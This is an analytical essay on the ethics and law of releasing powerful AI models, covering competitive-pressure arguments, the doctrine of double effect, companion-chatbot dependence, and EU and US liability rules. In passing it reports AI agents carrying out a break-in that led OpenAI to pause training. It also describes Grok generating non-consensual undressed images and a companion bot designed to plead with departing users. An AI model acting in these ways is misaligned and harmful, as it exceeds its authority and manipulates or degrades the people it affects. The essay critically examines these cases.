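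### How soon did the others catch up?

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public, is the best test so far of whether others would release something similar anyway.

Sixty-three days later, Anthropic itself released the first comparable model that the public could use, Fable 5, with filters. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, just under five months after the April announcement. Astra had met OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so its hacking abilities were probably comparable. So a rival did release something similar within months, but with safeguards meant to keep the dangerous abilities from the public.

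GLM 5.3, a freely available model, may have come closer to doing that. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the commentary on a cybersecurity blog, rates it as highly as the restricted Mythos 5. If that is right, people who wanted such abilities had an alternative by mid-August, a little over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But one blogger's opinion is weak evidence, and models that seem equally good in daily use may differ greatly in how well they can attack a protected network.

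These dates partly support the argument, since a company that expected to keep such abilities from others for years would have been wrong. They also show why a delay can be worthwhile, since the hypothetical defenders who fix 1,000 flaws a month would have fixed about 5,000 by the time Astra arrived.

It is much less clear that Anthropic's restraint changed what its rivals did. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber in the same month, but it may have already planned to. It paused training in the summer, but this followed a break-in by its own agents. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, OpenAI might have felt freer to release its own models without restrictions, but nobody can observe what would have happened. Announcing the model may even have pushed rivals to go faster by showing them what was possible.

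Anthropic has also held back more on releasing models than on building them. Axios reported that the company had no plan to release Model 2 but was not slowing development broadly. Keeping the model internal prevents rivals from distilling it, which removes one way a release could speed them up. But rivals still face competitive pressure if they know, or guess, that Anthropic is using the model to build the next one.

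### Glover's bandits

Philosophers discussed this excuse long before AI companies used it. In his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", Jonathan Glover considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did the work, but says that someone else will do it if he refuses.

Glover separates the argument that others would do the same anyway from the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagines 100 bandits who come upon 100 villagers, each with a bowl of 100 beans. If each bandit steals one bowl, each has plainly harmed somebody. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, all the food is still gone, but every bandit can say that he harmed nobody, because no villager would notice the loss of one bean. Glover replies that the harm is divisible, and that each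 bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager.

This reasoning works well for harms that build up gradually. If five chatbots each make students slightly worse at writing, no developer can excuse itself by saying that its own part is too small to notice. It works less well for the terrorist attack, where one model is enough and the other four add very little. Glover took more seriously the excuse that someone else will do it anyway. He accepted that refusing may sometimes leave the direct result unchanged, but thought people should also count the side effects of their choices, including the example they set. A leading AI company's example probably matters more than one scientist's, since many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. GovAI worries that these companies may now copy Anthropic's weaker commitments but not its Risk Reports.

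Derek Parfit gave a different reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arguing that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. The five developers together cause nearly all the risk of the attack, so on this view each may be acting wrongly although each adds almost nothing to the risk. Williams and colleagues give a similar example, in which a worker falls ill after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. Each mine's operator could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. If that excused one operator, it would excuse them all, and nobody would be responsible for his illness.

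Pointing to shared responsibility is a good reply to a company that says it did nothing wrong, but it is less useful for helping a company decide what to do next when the other four won't stop. Withdrawing alone would save an expected 10 lives a year, but if the model also does some good, losing that good might outweigh the lives saved.

Anthropic also argues that someone else would not only do the same thing but do it worse. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a case like this in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job researching them. If he refuses, the job will go to a rival who would pursue the research with more zeal. Williams thought that George should take the job if only the consequences counted, but that judging by consequences alone left out something important about his integrity.

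Even someone who cares only about consequences should check whether George does the work less zealously than his rival would have. If he becomes the most productive weapons chemist in the country, he can no longer use that excuse. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic probably has the most capable models in the world. The company can still argue that its safeguards and research make it better than whoever would take its place, but it can't claim to be slowing the work down.

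A developer that blames its choices on competition has a strong reason to try to change how developers compete. In the five-model example, one company that withdraws alone saves an expected 10 lives a year, while an agreement among all five saves 1,040. GovAI complained in the spring that Anthropic's efforts to get stronger regulation fell short of what its own argument implied. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules that would require developers to test for severe risks and publish the results, and conceded that transparency alone is not sufficient. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* calls for a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to coordinate its pace "as soon as possible". These proposals partly answer GovAI's complaint, but none yet requires a competitor to wait.

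## Does the doctrine of double effect permit these releases?

A developer that points to its competitors is defending a release by its consequences, since it argues that holding back would make the world no safer. According to the doctrine of double effect, consequences are not all that matters. It can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm, for the same good, as an end or a means. Developers nearly always describe the harms from their models as side effects, so the doctrine seems to offer the defence they need.

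### The four conditions

The doctrine goes back to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who believed that a private person may never intend to kill but may defend himself. In *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, an article of his *Summa Theologica*, he reconciled these beliefs by arguing that one act can have two effects, "only one of which is intended". The defender intends to save his own life, and the attacker's death is "beside the intention". But a defender who uses more violence than he needs acts unlawfully, even if his intention is good.

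Scholars disagree about what Aquinas meant by "intended". On one reading, he only forbade the defender to want the attacker's death for its own sake, and would have let him choose it as a means. The Jesuit theologian Joseph Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949), rejects that reading. He also gives a much-quoted version of the doctrine, under which a person may do something that he foresees will have a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold:

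1. The action itself is good, or at least morally neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. There is a "proportionately grave reason" for permitting the bad effect.

Philosophers usually illustrate the doctrine with two bomber pilots. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's morale. A tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that the bombs will kill civilians nearby. Even if both are certain to kill the same number of people, the doctrine holds that the terror bomber acts wrongly because the deaths are his means, while the tactical bomber may act permissibly if the target is important enough. A simple way to tell them apart is to ask whether the plan would still work if every civilian somehow survived. The terror bomber's plan would fail, while the tactical bomber would be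 relieved and could still destroy his target.

### Walzer's addition

Michael Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, thinks these conditions are too lenient on the tactical bomber. He gives the example of Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War. Richards's unit was clearing a French village by throwing bombs into cellars where German soldiers might be hiding. Richards and a companion shouted into one cellar twice, heard nothing, and were about to pull the pins when a young woman came up the steps. Her family had been too frightened to answer. Shouting was dangerous because Germans in the cellar could have come out firing. The four conditions would have permitted Richards to throw the bombs without warning, since he intended to kill only soldiers and the policy would probably have done more good than harm over time. Walzer thinks Richards was still right to shout, and that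 people should expect any soldier to do the same.

Walzer writes that "simply not to intend the death of civilians is too easy". He wants the soldier also to intend to reduce the foreseeable harm as far as possible, "accepting costs to himself". He doesn't say exactly how much risk a soldier must accept, because this varies with the target, the urgency and the available technology, but he thinks civilians have a right to "due care". This requirement is separate from proportionality, so an attack can meet either one and fail the other. For example, soldiers may take great care and still kill too many people for the value of their target.

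### Do developers use the doctrine?

No developer appears to have defended a release by naming the doctrine. People seldom mention it explicitly even in arguments about research that others could misuse, according to Briggle's encyclopedia article *Double Effect and Dual Use* (2005). But some of the companies' rules resemble parts of it. Anthropic's cost-benefit test is a kind of proportionality condition. OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk is closer to Walzer's second intention.

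In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, the computer scientists Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) translated the doctrine into formal logic so that engineers could build machines that comply with it or check whether an existing system does. Their work addresses what a machine may do, not whether a company may release it.

### A model that slightly raises the risk of a biological attack

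Suppose Lark, the invented model, helps thousands of biologists plan experiments. Its developer estimates that, with safeguards, the model adds a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, or 10 expected deaths a year.

The release easily passes the tests of action, intention and means. Helping biologists is good, and the company doesn't want an attack. An attack would not help it sell subscriptions or help anyone cure a disease, and the plan can succeed fully without one.

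The release would pass the doctrine's tests of intention and means just as easily if the chance of an attack were 1 in 10, because a side effect does not become a means by becoming more likely. Only the proportionality test can distinguish a tiny risk from an outrageous one.

The Catholic tradition has more to offer here than a bare instruction to weigh good against bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites five considerations that the theologian Peter Cataldo draws from it, and each applies to Lark:

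- **How bad the effect is.** A million deaths would be among the worst things any company had ever contributed to.
- **How much it depends on the act.** If attackers could get equally good help from another model, Lark matters less. This is the argument from marginal risk in an older form.
- **How near it is to the act.** Between the release and the deaths, somebody has to decide to attack, obtain materials, do difficult laboratory work and succeed.
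- **How certain it is.** A 1 in 100,000 chance is far from certain.
- **How strong the duty to prevent it is.** A company that built and sells the model has a stronger duty than a bystander.

The severity of the attack and the company's duty count against the release, and the other three considerations favour it. But the list includes no method for combining them. Mangan warns that the doctrine is not a "mathematical formula", and that moralists often reach opposite conclusions about identical cases.

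Estimates of harm do not necessarily settle whether a reason is proportionate either. In *Gain-of-Function Research*, a study of experiments that can make viruses more dangerous, Selgelid (2016) imagines a choice about bird flu. If scientists do not do the research, there is a 10% chance that the virus will naturally cause a pandemic that kills 100 million people, or 10 million expected deaths. If they do it, they may find better ways to control the disease, and expected deaths fall to 9.66 million. That figure includes a 1 in 1,000 chance that an accident or an attacker will release an especially dangerous strain and kill at least a billion people. Someone who wants to minimise expected deaths will do the research, while someone who wants to avoid the worst possible outcome will refuse. Both can claim to have a proportionate reason, because the doctrine does not specify how cautious to be.

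Walzer's addition is more useful to a developer because it requires definite action: Lark's developer has to look for ways to reduce the risk further and accept some loss of its own to do so. OpenAI did something like this when it delayed training and paid for expensive monitoring before releasing Astra. Filters are a less clear example. When Anthropic blocks harmless biology questions, it may lose some customers, but much of the burden falls on biologists. Walzer requires soldiers to accept risks themselves rather than pass them to the villagers, so the biologists' burden would not count toward meeting his requirement.

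The demand for due care also covers mistakes. In the article that follows the one on self-defence, Aquinas argues that someone who does a lawful thing without enough care "does not escape being guilty of murder" if a person dies as a result. By that standard, good intentions would not have excused Anthropic if a contractor had built a weapon during the eleven months when the company's biological filters were off, though nobody is known to have done so.

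Walzer allows people to relax their precautions in an emergency. A gas company working under a street must normally follow strict safety rules, but it may take more risks if a neighbouring street is about to explode. Developers who feel pressed by competitors might appeal to this example. It would support them only if delaying a release endangered other people, because Walzer relaxes the rules to prevent an explosion, not to help the company compete.

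### A companion that some users come to depend on

Suppose the company also sells Lark as a companion for people who want someone to talk to. Most users enjoy it, but some come to rely on it so heavily that they sleep badly and stop seeing their friends. Offering conversation is harmless in itself, and presumably nobody at the company wants users to lose their friends. It is harder to say whether the company uses their dependence as a means of making money.

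A subscription costs $10 a month, and a million people sign up. Most keep it for four months, but 5% become dependent and keep it for two years. The dependent users provide $12 million of the $50 million in revenue. If they had left after four months, revenue would have been $40 million.

| | If nobody became dependent | With 5% dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $40 million | $50 million |
| Profit if the service costs $35 million | $5 million | $15 million |
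| Profit if the service costs $45 million | A loss of $5 million | $5 million |

If the service costs $35 million, the company would make money even if nobody became dependent. The dependence is then a profitable side effect, and the release passes the test of means. If the service costs $45 million, the company makes money only because some people can't stop using it. A manager who knows this and goes ahead is in a position uncomfortably like the terror bomber's, because his plan would fail without the harm.

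The manager might have one defence left, which rests on the philosopher Frances Kamm's distinction between doing something *in order to* produce an effect and doing it *because* it will have that effect. In her example, a host would like to give a party but doesn't want to clean up alone. She knows her guests will feel indebted and help, so she gives the party because they will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel that way. Kamm calls this the doctrine of triple effect, one of the versions that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord formalised. The manager could similarly claim that he offers the companion to provide conversation, and goes ahead only because the dependent users will cover the costs.

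This defence permits a lot, but it fails when the company intends to make users dependent. The company intends this if it programs the companion to plead with users who try to leave, or if it tests several personalities and keeps the one that lonely people find hardest to give up.

Using a harm as a means is not always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of surgeons who amputate limbs to save lives. But the surgeon's patient benefits from the operation and normally agrees to it, whereas the dependent subscriber loses sleep and friends so that the company can pay its bills.

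Even if the dependence is a side effect, the company needs a good enough reason to permit it, and Walzer would expect the company to try to reduce it. Suppose a nightly time limit would halve the number of dependent users and reduce revenue by $5 million. The company with costs of $35 million would still make $10 million. The company with costs of $45 million would lose all its profit, so it would have a strong incentive to find fault with time limits.

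### How close does a harm have to be?

The manager could also try to describe his plan more narrowly, by saying that he needs people to renew their subscriptions but does not need them to be lonely or tired. He would be delighted if they slept well, saw their friends and still kept paying for two years.

Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that even the terror bomber doesn't strictly need civilians to die. He needs the enemy to believe they are dead until the war ends, and he would not mind if they then turned out to be alive. If this reasoning excuses the manager, it seems to excuse the bomber too, and the doctrine no longer forbids anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear solution has emerged.

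Some defenders of the doctrine accept a narrow account of intention. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article describes Lawrence Masek's proposal to interpret people's intentions as strictly as possible, while separating side effects that motivate them from those that do not. On that account, the manager might not intend his users' loneliness, but he could hardly deny that the revenue from their dependence motivated him.

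Warren Quinn instead broadened the doctrine. He asked whether the harm comes from deliberately involving the victims in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose. If it does, the agent needs a stronger justification than for an ordinary side effect, even if the harm itself is of no use to him. The terror bomber involves his victims in this way, and so does the manager, who draws people into long conversations because long conversations bring in money. By contrast, Lark's developer does not involve the victims of a biological attack in anything, and they may never have heard of Lark.

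Quinn's test suits companion chatbots better than asking only whether a company wants its users to suffer. OpenAI did not need anyone to be deluded when it restored GPT-4o to subscribers who missed its warmth. But if critics were right to blame that warmth for users' delusions, the harm came through the relationship OpenAI was selling, so on Quinn's view the company needed a stronger justification than usual.

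The test may be too broad. A gym involves its members in exercise to make money, and a few of them hurt their backs. Most people would not compare the gym to a terror bomber, presumably because the members know that exercise can injure them and have accepted the risk. An adult who understood what a companion chatbot might do to her could accept the risk in the same way. It is much harder to believe that a 14-year-old, or somebody who is already dependent on the chatbot, could do so.

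### Whose intention?

A soldier may know why he threw a bomb, but a company's intention is harder to identify because its people can have different aims for the same product. The designer of an AI companion may want to comfort people, the head of growth may want them to come back every day, and the chief executive may not have thought about its purpose.

A company's metrics and rewards are better evidence of its intentions than its public statements. If staff get bonuses for the number of hours that users spend with the companion, the company intends those hours. Walzer's second intention also has the practical advantage of being easier to check, since outsiders can often see whether a company delayed a product or gave up revenue to protect people. Even this evidence can be ambiguous. Character.AI gave up business when it banned teenagers from open-ended chats, but it was facing lawsuits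 at the time.

Outsiders' judgements of intention have a further weakness, because people can call a harm intentional even when it was only a foreseen side effect. Joshua Knobe demonstrated this in 2003 with 78 people in a Manhattan park. Some of them read about a vice-president who tells the chairman of his company that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he does not care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment. Of those who read this version, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally.

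The others read the same story, except that the programme would help the environment. The chairman gave the same answer and the environment benefited, but only 23% said he had helped it intentionally.

The chairman's attitude is identical in the two stories, so the difference must come from how people feel about the result. Richard Holton, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that people break a norm intentionally if they do so knowingly, but follow it intentionally only if they mean to. Whatever the explanation, it is hard to settle what a company intended before judging whether it acted wrongly. A critic who already thinks a release was wrong will tend to call its harms intentional, and give the company no credit for benefits it seemed to value only for the money.

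Under the doctrine, the chairman did not intend the damage, because he wanted only the profit and the damage was not a means to it. But he still has no defence, because he never considered whether the profit was worth the damage and made no effort to reduce the damage. The 82% were therefore right to blame him, though they may have chosen the wrong word for what he did.

### Certain harms and small risks

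The doctrine's traditional examples concern harms that are certain or very likely, such as civilian deaths in a bombing. Suzanne Uniacke (2013), in *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, explains that in fuller statements of the doctrine, a practically certain harm counts more heavily than one that is only probable. This rule is sensible for a doctor with one patient but hard to apply to a product with millions of users.

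In a given month, for example, Lark's bad medical advice is very unlikely to injure any particular user but practically certain to injure someone. The company should treat the harm as certain because its decision to release the model affects all users.

The doctrine is also difficult to apply to risks. Its defenders often apply it to dangerous surgery, claiming that the surgeon foresees but does not intend the risk that the patient will die. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article argues that the surgeon does intend to expose the patient to this risk, though she does not intend his death, because she chose the operation for being less risky than leaving him untreated. If the operation is permissible, it is because it carries the lower risk, rather than because the risk is a side effect.

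A developer reasons like this surgeon when it releases a model on the grounds that a less careful company would otherwise take its place. It is deliberately imposing one risk to avoid a larger one, so it cannot claim merely to foresee the risk it imposes. It has to show that the other risk was larger. The surgeon's choice is also easier to justify because her patient can refuse the operation.

### When somebody else does the harm

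If Lark helps with a biological attack, the attacker will be someone other than its developer. Thomas Douglas's *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (2014) describes a view that scientists have often adopted in such cases, "scientific isolationism", which holds that they may decide what to research without morally judging how others are likely to use it. A developer would take a similar position if it said that its job was to build models and that misuse was a matter for the police.

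Uniacke rejects this kind of separation. She sees no reason why the doctrine could not apply to harms that come about through other people, though she doubts that the misuse of research is a typical case of double effect, because the harm is uncertain, indirect and depends on another person's choice. One of her examples is a bartender who takes due care but knows that, sooner or later, he will almost certainly serve somebody who then drives drunk and may kill someone. The bartender does not intend the crash, and the driver is to blame for it, but the bartender did supply the alcohol.

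Uniacke suggests that a person must answer for what somebody else does if that person could reasonably foresee it and provided the means or opportunity. That person also has a stronger duty than a bystander to prevent the harm. Developers that describe a form of misuse in a system card and then release the model have plainly foreseen it, and if their safeguards fail, they have provided the means. By this reasoning, the warnings in a system card increase what a developer owes to the people who might get hurt.

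Catholic moralists have thought about such cases for centuries under the heading of cooperation in wrongdoing, which Mangan lists among the subjects where the doctrine is especially necessary. They distinguish two kinds:

- Formal cooperation means sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, as the lookout does in a robbery. It is always wrong.
- Material cooperation means helping without sharing the purpose, as a shopkeeper might by selling the robber a crowbar. It can be permissible for a good enough reason, and the reason must be stronger if the crime is worse or the help is closer to it.

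If the customer mentions which house he is going to rob, selling him the crowbar becomes very hard to justify, though it is still material cooperation, since the shopkeeper may have no interest in the robbery. Moralists also consider taking part in the wrongful act itself much more serious than supplying something used in it.

By these standards, Lark's developer cooperates materially and remotely if a terrorist uses the model as one source of advice among many. The cooperation becomes less remote if the company discovers what the terrorist is doing and leaves his account open. This is a reason for companies to watch for misuse, even though they will then know more about it. A shopkeeper who sells crowbars to robbers is no less responsible because he avoided hearing their plans, and the same is true of a company that avoids learning how its model is misused.

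xAI was much closer to the wrong when users of X asked Grok to undress women in photographs. Grok did not just give advice that somebody might use later. It made the images and posted them. There is no public proof that anyone at xAI wanted the women humiliated, so this was not clearly formal cooperation. But the company's own product carried out the act, on the company's own website, and the company was slow to stop it. It would have needed an extremely good reason, and an image tool's entertainment value is not one. A tool built only to undress people without their consent would be worse still, and would fail Mangan's requirement that the action itself be good or neutral.

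Open weights make it difficult to fulfil the duty to prevent misuse. A bartender who sees a drunk customer reach for his car keys can call a taxi, but a developer that has published a model's weights has no similar chance to intervene. It has to prevent misuse before release, and sometimes the only way to do that is not to publish. In *Ethical and philosophical consideration of the dual-use dilemma in the biological sciences*, Miller and Selgelid (2008) likewise argue that scientists should sometimes avoid a research project when the potential for harmful misuse is great.

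### Does intention matter at all?

Some philosophers think this focus on intention is a mistake. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory next to a children's hospital. She thought it would be very strange to tell him that the answer depends on what he would intend as he dropped the bombs, since what he needs to know about is the factory and the children. T. M. Scanlon similarly argued that a bad intention can show what is wrong with a person's reasoning without making an otherwise permissible act wrong.

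The two companies with companion chatbots illustrate this objection. They sell the same product to the same number of people, and 50,000 of each company's users become dependent. Yet one company may pass the test of means and the other fail it because their costs differ by $10 million, which seems irrelevant to whether either company wronged its users.

Alison McIntyre raises a different objection, that other principles justify the acts the doctrine is used to defend. It may be permissible for a doctor to give a dying patient a dangerous painkiller, but that is because the patient is in agony, has agreed to the drug and has no safer alternative. Given those reasons, it adds little to say that the doctor did not intend the death. This seems right about the model that raises the risk of a biological attack. Nobody accuses its developer of wanting an attack, and whether the release is justified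 depends on the size of the risk, the value of the benefits and whether the company took enough care.

Joseph Boyle defended the doctrine by arguing that people can't have absolute rules without it. Nobody could obey a rule against ever causing bad side effects, because almost every action has some, and so does doing nothing. But people can always avoid harming others on purpose. To guarantee that its models never hurt anyone, a developer would have to close, and even then a patient might miss a diagnosis that a model would have made. But it could promise never to make money by making its users worse off, and keep that promise in every product.

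Intention also helps to predict what a company will do next, which even Thomson and Scanlon could accept as a reason to care about it. The company with costs of $35 million can treat dependence as a fault and fix it, but the one with costs of $45 million would lose its profit by doing so, and will probably find reasons to doubt the evidence, delay the time limit or ask for more research. A regulator might therefore learn more from a company's budget than from its system card.

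## What do law and other fields require before a foreseen harm may be accepted?

The doctrine of double effect requires a serious reason for permitting a harm, but it usually lets the person who wants to act judge whether it is serious enough. Lawmakers, courts and regulators have had to settle that question between people who disagree, often about products and activities that also do a lot of good. Some of their rules now cover AI models directly, and others come from fields that have dealt with foreseen harms for much longer.

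### What the EU's code requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Most of these developers have agreed to do so by following the safety chapter of the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

A developer that signs the code must decide how much risk is acceptable and explain why. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, it must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It then tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and applies its criteria with a safety margin. The margin must account for test errors, later improvements in the model, and safeguards being bypassed or switched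 off. Anthropic's public ratings in February 2026 did not account for filters being switched off.

The developer may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before release, it must also send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its conclusion and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Anthropic's public Risk Reports do not specify such conditions.

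The code's measures on acceptable risk do not mention benefits, so a signatory cannot offset a dangerous capability by promising to cure diseases. But each developer sets its own risk tiers, and a developer with high hopes for its model could set them leniently. The code therefore depends on the AI Office to challenge weak justifications. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand information, evaluate models itself, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

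Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reported that Meta refused to sign, citing "legal uncertainties" and measures it thought went far beyond the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it can choose another way to show compliance.

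### Do California and New York set a safety standard?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk. The developer chooses the thresholds, and the state does not set a maximum risk. An analysis for the California State Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach". In findings included in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, the legislature wrote that safety would also depend on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks, but it did not make such care a duty.

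Even so, the words "comply with" make a company's own promises enforceable. California could in principle ask a court to decide whether OpenAI broke its rule to "halt further development" when it continued some of its work on Astra. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make them vague, since a vague promise is harder to break.

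The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is much weaker than the one Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The original would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended law drops this prohibition, along with a requirement for annual independent audits, and closely follows California's law. Hochul had complained that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). American courts routinely apply the word "unreasonable" in negligence cases, even though it is vague.

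Both states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Lark's bad medical advice would injure 1,200 people a year but would not meet this definition, because each injury is a separate incident.

Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of an unsafe model, and override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text, so it is unclear how safe a model would have to be.

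### A harm that lawmakers refused to weigh

The EU is strictest about tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has banned AI systems intended for this purpose, with a similar ban for child sexual abuse material. The maker of an app that digitally undresses women cannot defend it by showing that customers enjoy it, that few women complain or that competitors offer the same thing.

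For general image tools, the ban applies if sexual images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent them and to correct reported misuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. The regulation does not specify what failure rate is low enough. In OpenAI's tests of its latest image model, about one in 193 prompts designed to produce forbidden sexual images succeeded, and a regulator could reasonably consider that rate either acceptable or too high.

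If the ban had applied a year earlier, xAI would have had trouble defending Grok, because the company had public warnings about the misuse and X took more than a week to stop it. But the ban covers only realistic images of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. Many of the pictures users asked Grok to make showed women in bikinis, and the ban would probably have allowed those pictures.

Violations can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, and victims can complain to the authorities or go to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban began. The digital rights group EDRi complained in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026)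 that lawmakers had rushed the ban and done nothing about companies that export prohibited systems from the EU. One day of noncompliance is weak evidence about whether the law will work, but even an absolute ban protects women only if someone enforces it.

### Negligence

Most foreseen harms have no special law of their own, so American victims rely on general liability rules. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and somebody is hurt as a result. In 1947 the judge Learned Hand suggested a formula for reasonable care, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while nobody was aboard. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the loss, the owner is negligent for leaving the precaution out when

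B < P × L

If a precaution only reduces the probability of harm, the comparison is between its cost and the expected loss it prevents. Suppose Lark's medical advice causes 1,200 injuries a year, each costing the victim $50,000, and the developer considers two safeguards in turn.

| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Injuries prevented | Loss prevented | Negligent to leave it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second model checks medical answers | $10 million | 600 | $30 million | Yes |
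| Doctors also review the riskiest answers | $40 million | 300 | $15 million | No |

The burden includes losses to users as well as money, so if the second model also blocked thousands of useful answers, that would count against it. In practice, juries rarely do this calculation, and a judge asks them what a reasonably careful company would have done.

A company that installs the first safeguard but not the second has taken reasonable care under this formula. The 600 people still injured every year would therefore lose a negligence claim and have to bear their losses themselves.

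Liability also works badly for catastrophes. Lark has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of disabling the grid and killing a million people. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the expected loss is $1 billion a year, and a precaution that halves the risk is worth up to $500 million a year. But a company worth $100 billion can't pay $10 trillion in damages. It can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected liability is only $10 million a year, and fear of lawsuits would lead it to spend no more than $5 million a year on the same precaution.

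A developer cannot escape a negligence claim just by showing that its competitors are equally careless. In another of Hand's cases, from 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios either, but Hand ruled that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

### Defective design and foreseeable misuse

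A victim can also argue that the product had a defective design. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and not using it made the product unreasonably dangerous. The alternative might be a nightly time limit for a companion chatbot that some users come to depend on, or the previous version of the model in the case of the April 2025 GPT-4o update.

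California's rule is tougher on manufacturers. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff who shows that a product's design caused an injury can require the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The plaintiff can also win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. OpenAI has not published an argument that the benefits of ChatGPT's design outweigh its risks, but it might have to make one to a California jury.

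A manufacturer generally also has to plan for foreseeable misuse. People stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so a chair that collapses under a standing adult may be defective even though its maker intended people to sit on it. A developer's system card could therefore become evidence against the developer, since it is hard to call a form of misuse unforeseeable after describing it. But the more a harm depends on another person's crime, the easier it is for the developer to argue that the criminal caused it. Since January 2026, defendants in California cannot escape liability by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

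Courts have only begun to apply these rules to chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the judge ruled in May 2025 that the app could count as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, rather than about the ideas in the conversations. She also let the negligence claim proceed, because the company had allegedly created a foreseeable risk. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and the case settled before anyone had to prove them.

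Design and ideas will be hard to distinguish. A missing age check is clearly part of the design, but a chatbot's tendency to agree with users is both a product of its training and a feature of what it writes.

An EU directive that member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026 treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defects, even if they took reasonable care. A court can presume a defect if the technology is too complex for the victim to prove one. The 600 people whom Lark still injures would have a better chance of compensation under the directive, though they would have to persuade a court that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect.

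### Medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug only if its manufacturer shows that it works and that its benefits outweigh its risks for the intended patients. The manufacturer has to produce this evidence, usually from controlled trials, before selling the drug. The FDA also considers how serious the illness is and what other treatments exist, though a new drug does not have to be better than them.

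In 2004 the FDA approved natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, but its makers withdrew it three months later after patients developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. The FDA let it return in 2006, when the estimated risk of infection was about 1 in 1,000, because it helped people with few good alternatives. Doctors could prescribe it only through a programme that registered every patient and warned them of the danger. Restricted releases of AI models have a similar purpose, but in natalizumab's case the FDA, rather than the manufacturer, decided whether the benefits justified the risk.

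A regulator that treated Lark like a medicine would require evidence for each use. Evidence that the model helps biologists would not justify offering it to lonely teenagers, just as evidence that a drug treats cancer would not justify selling it for headaches.

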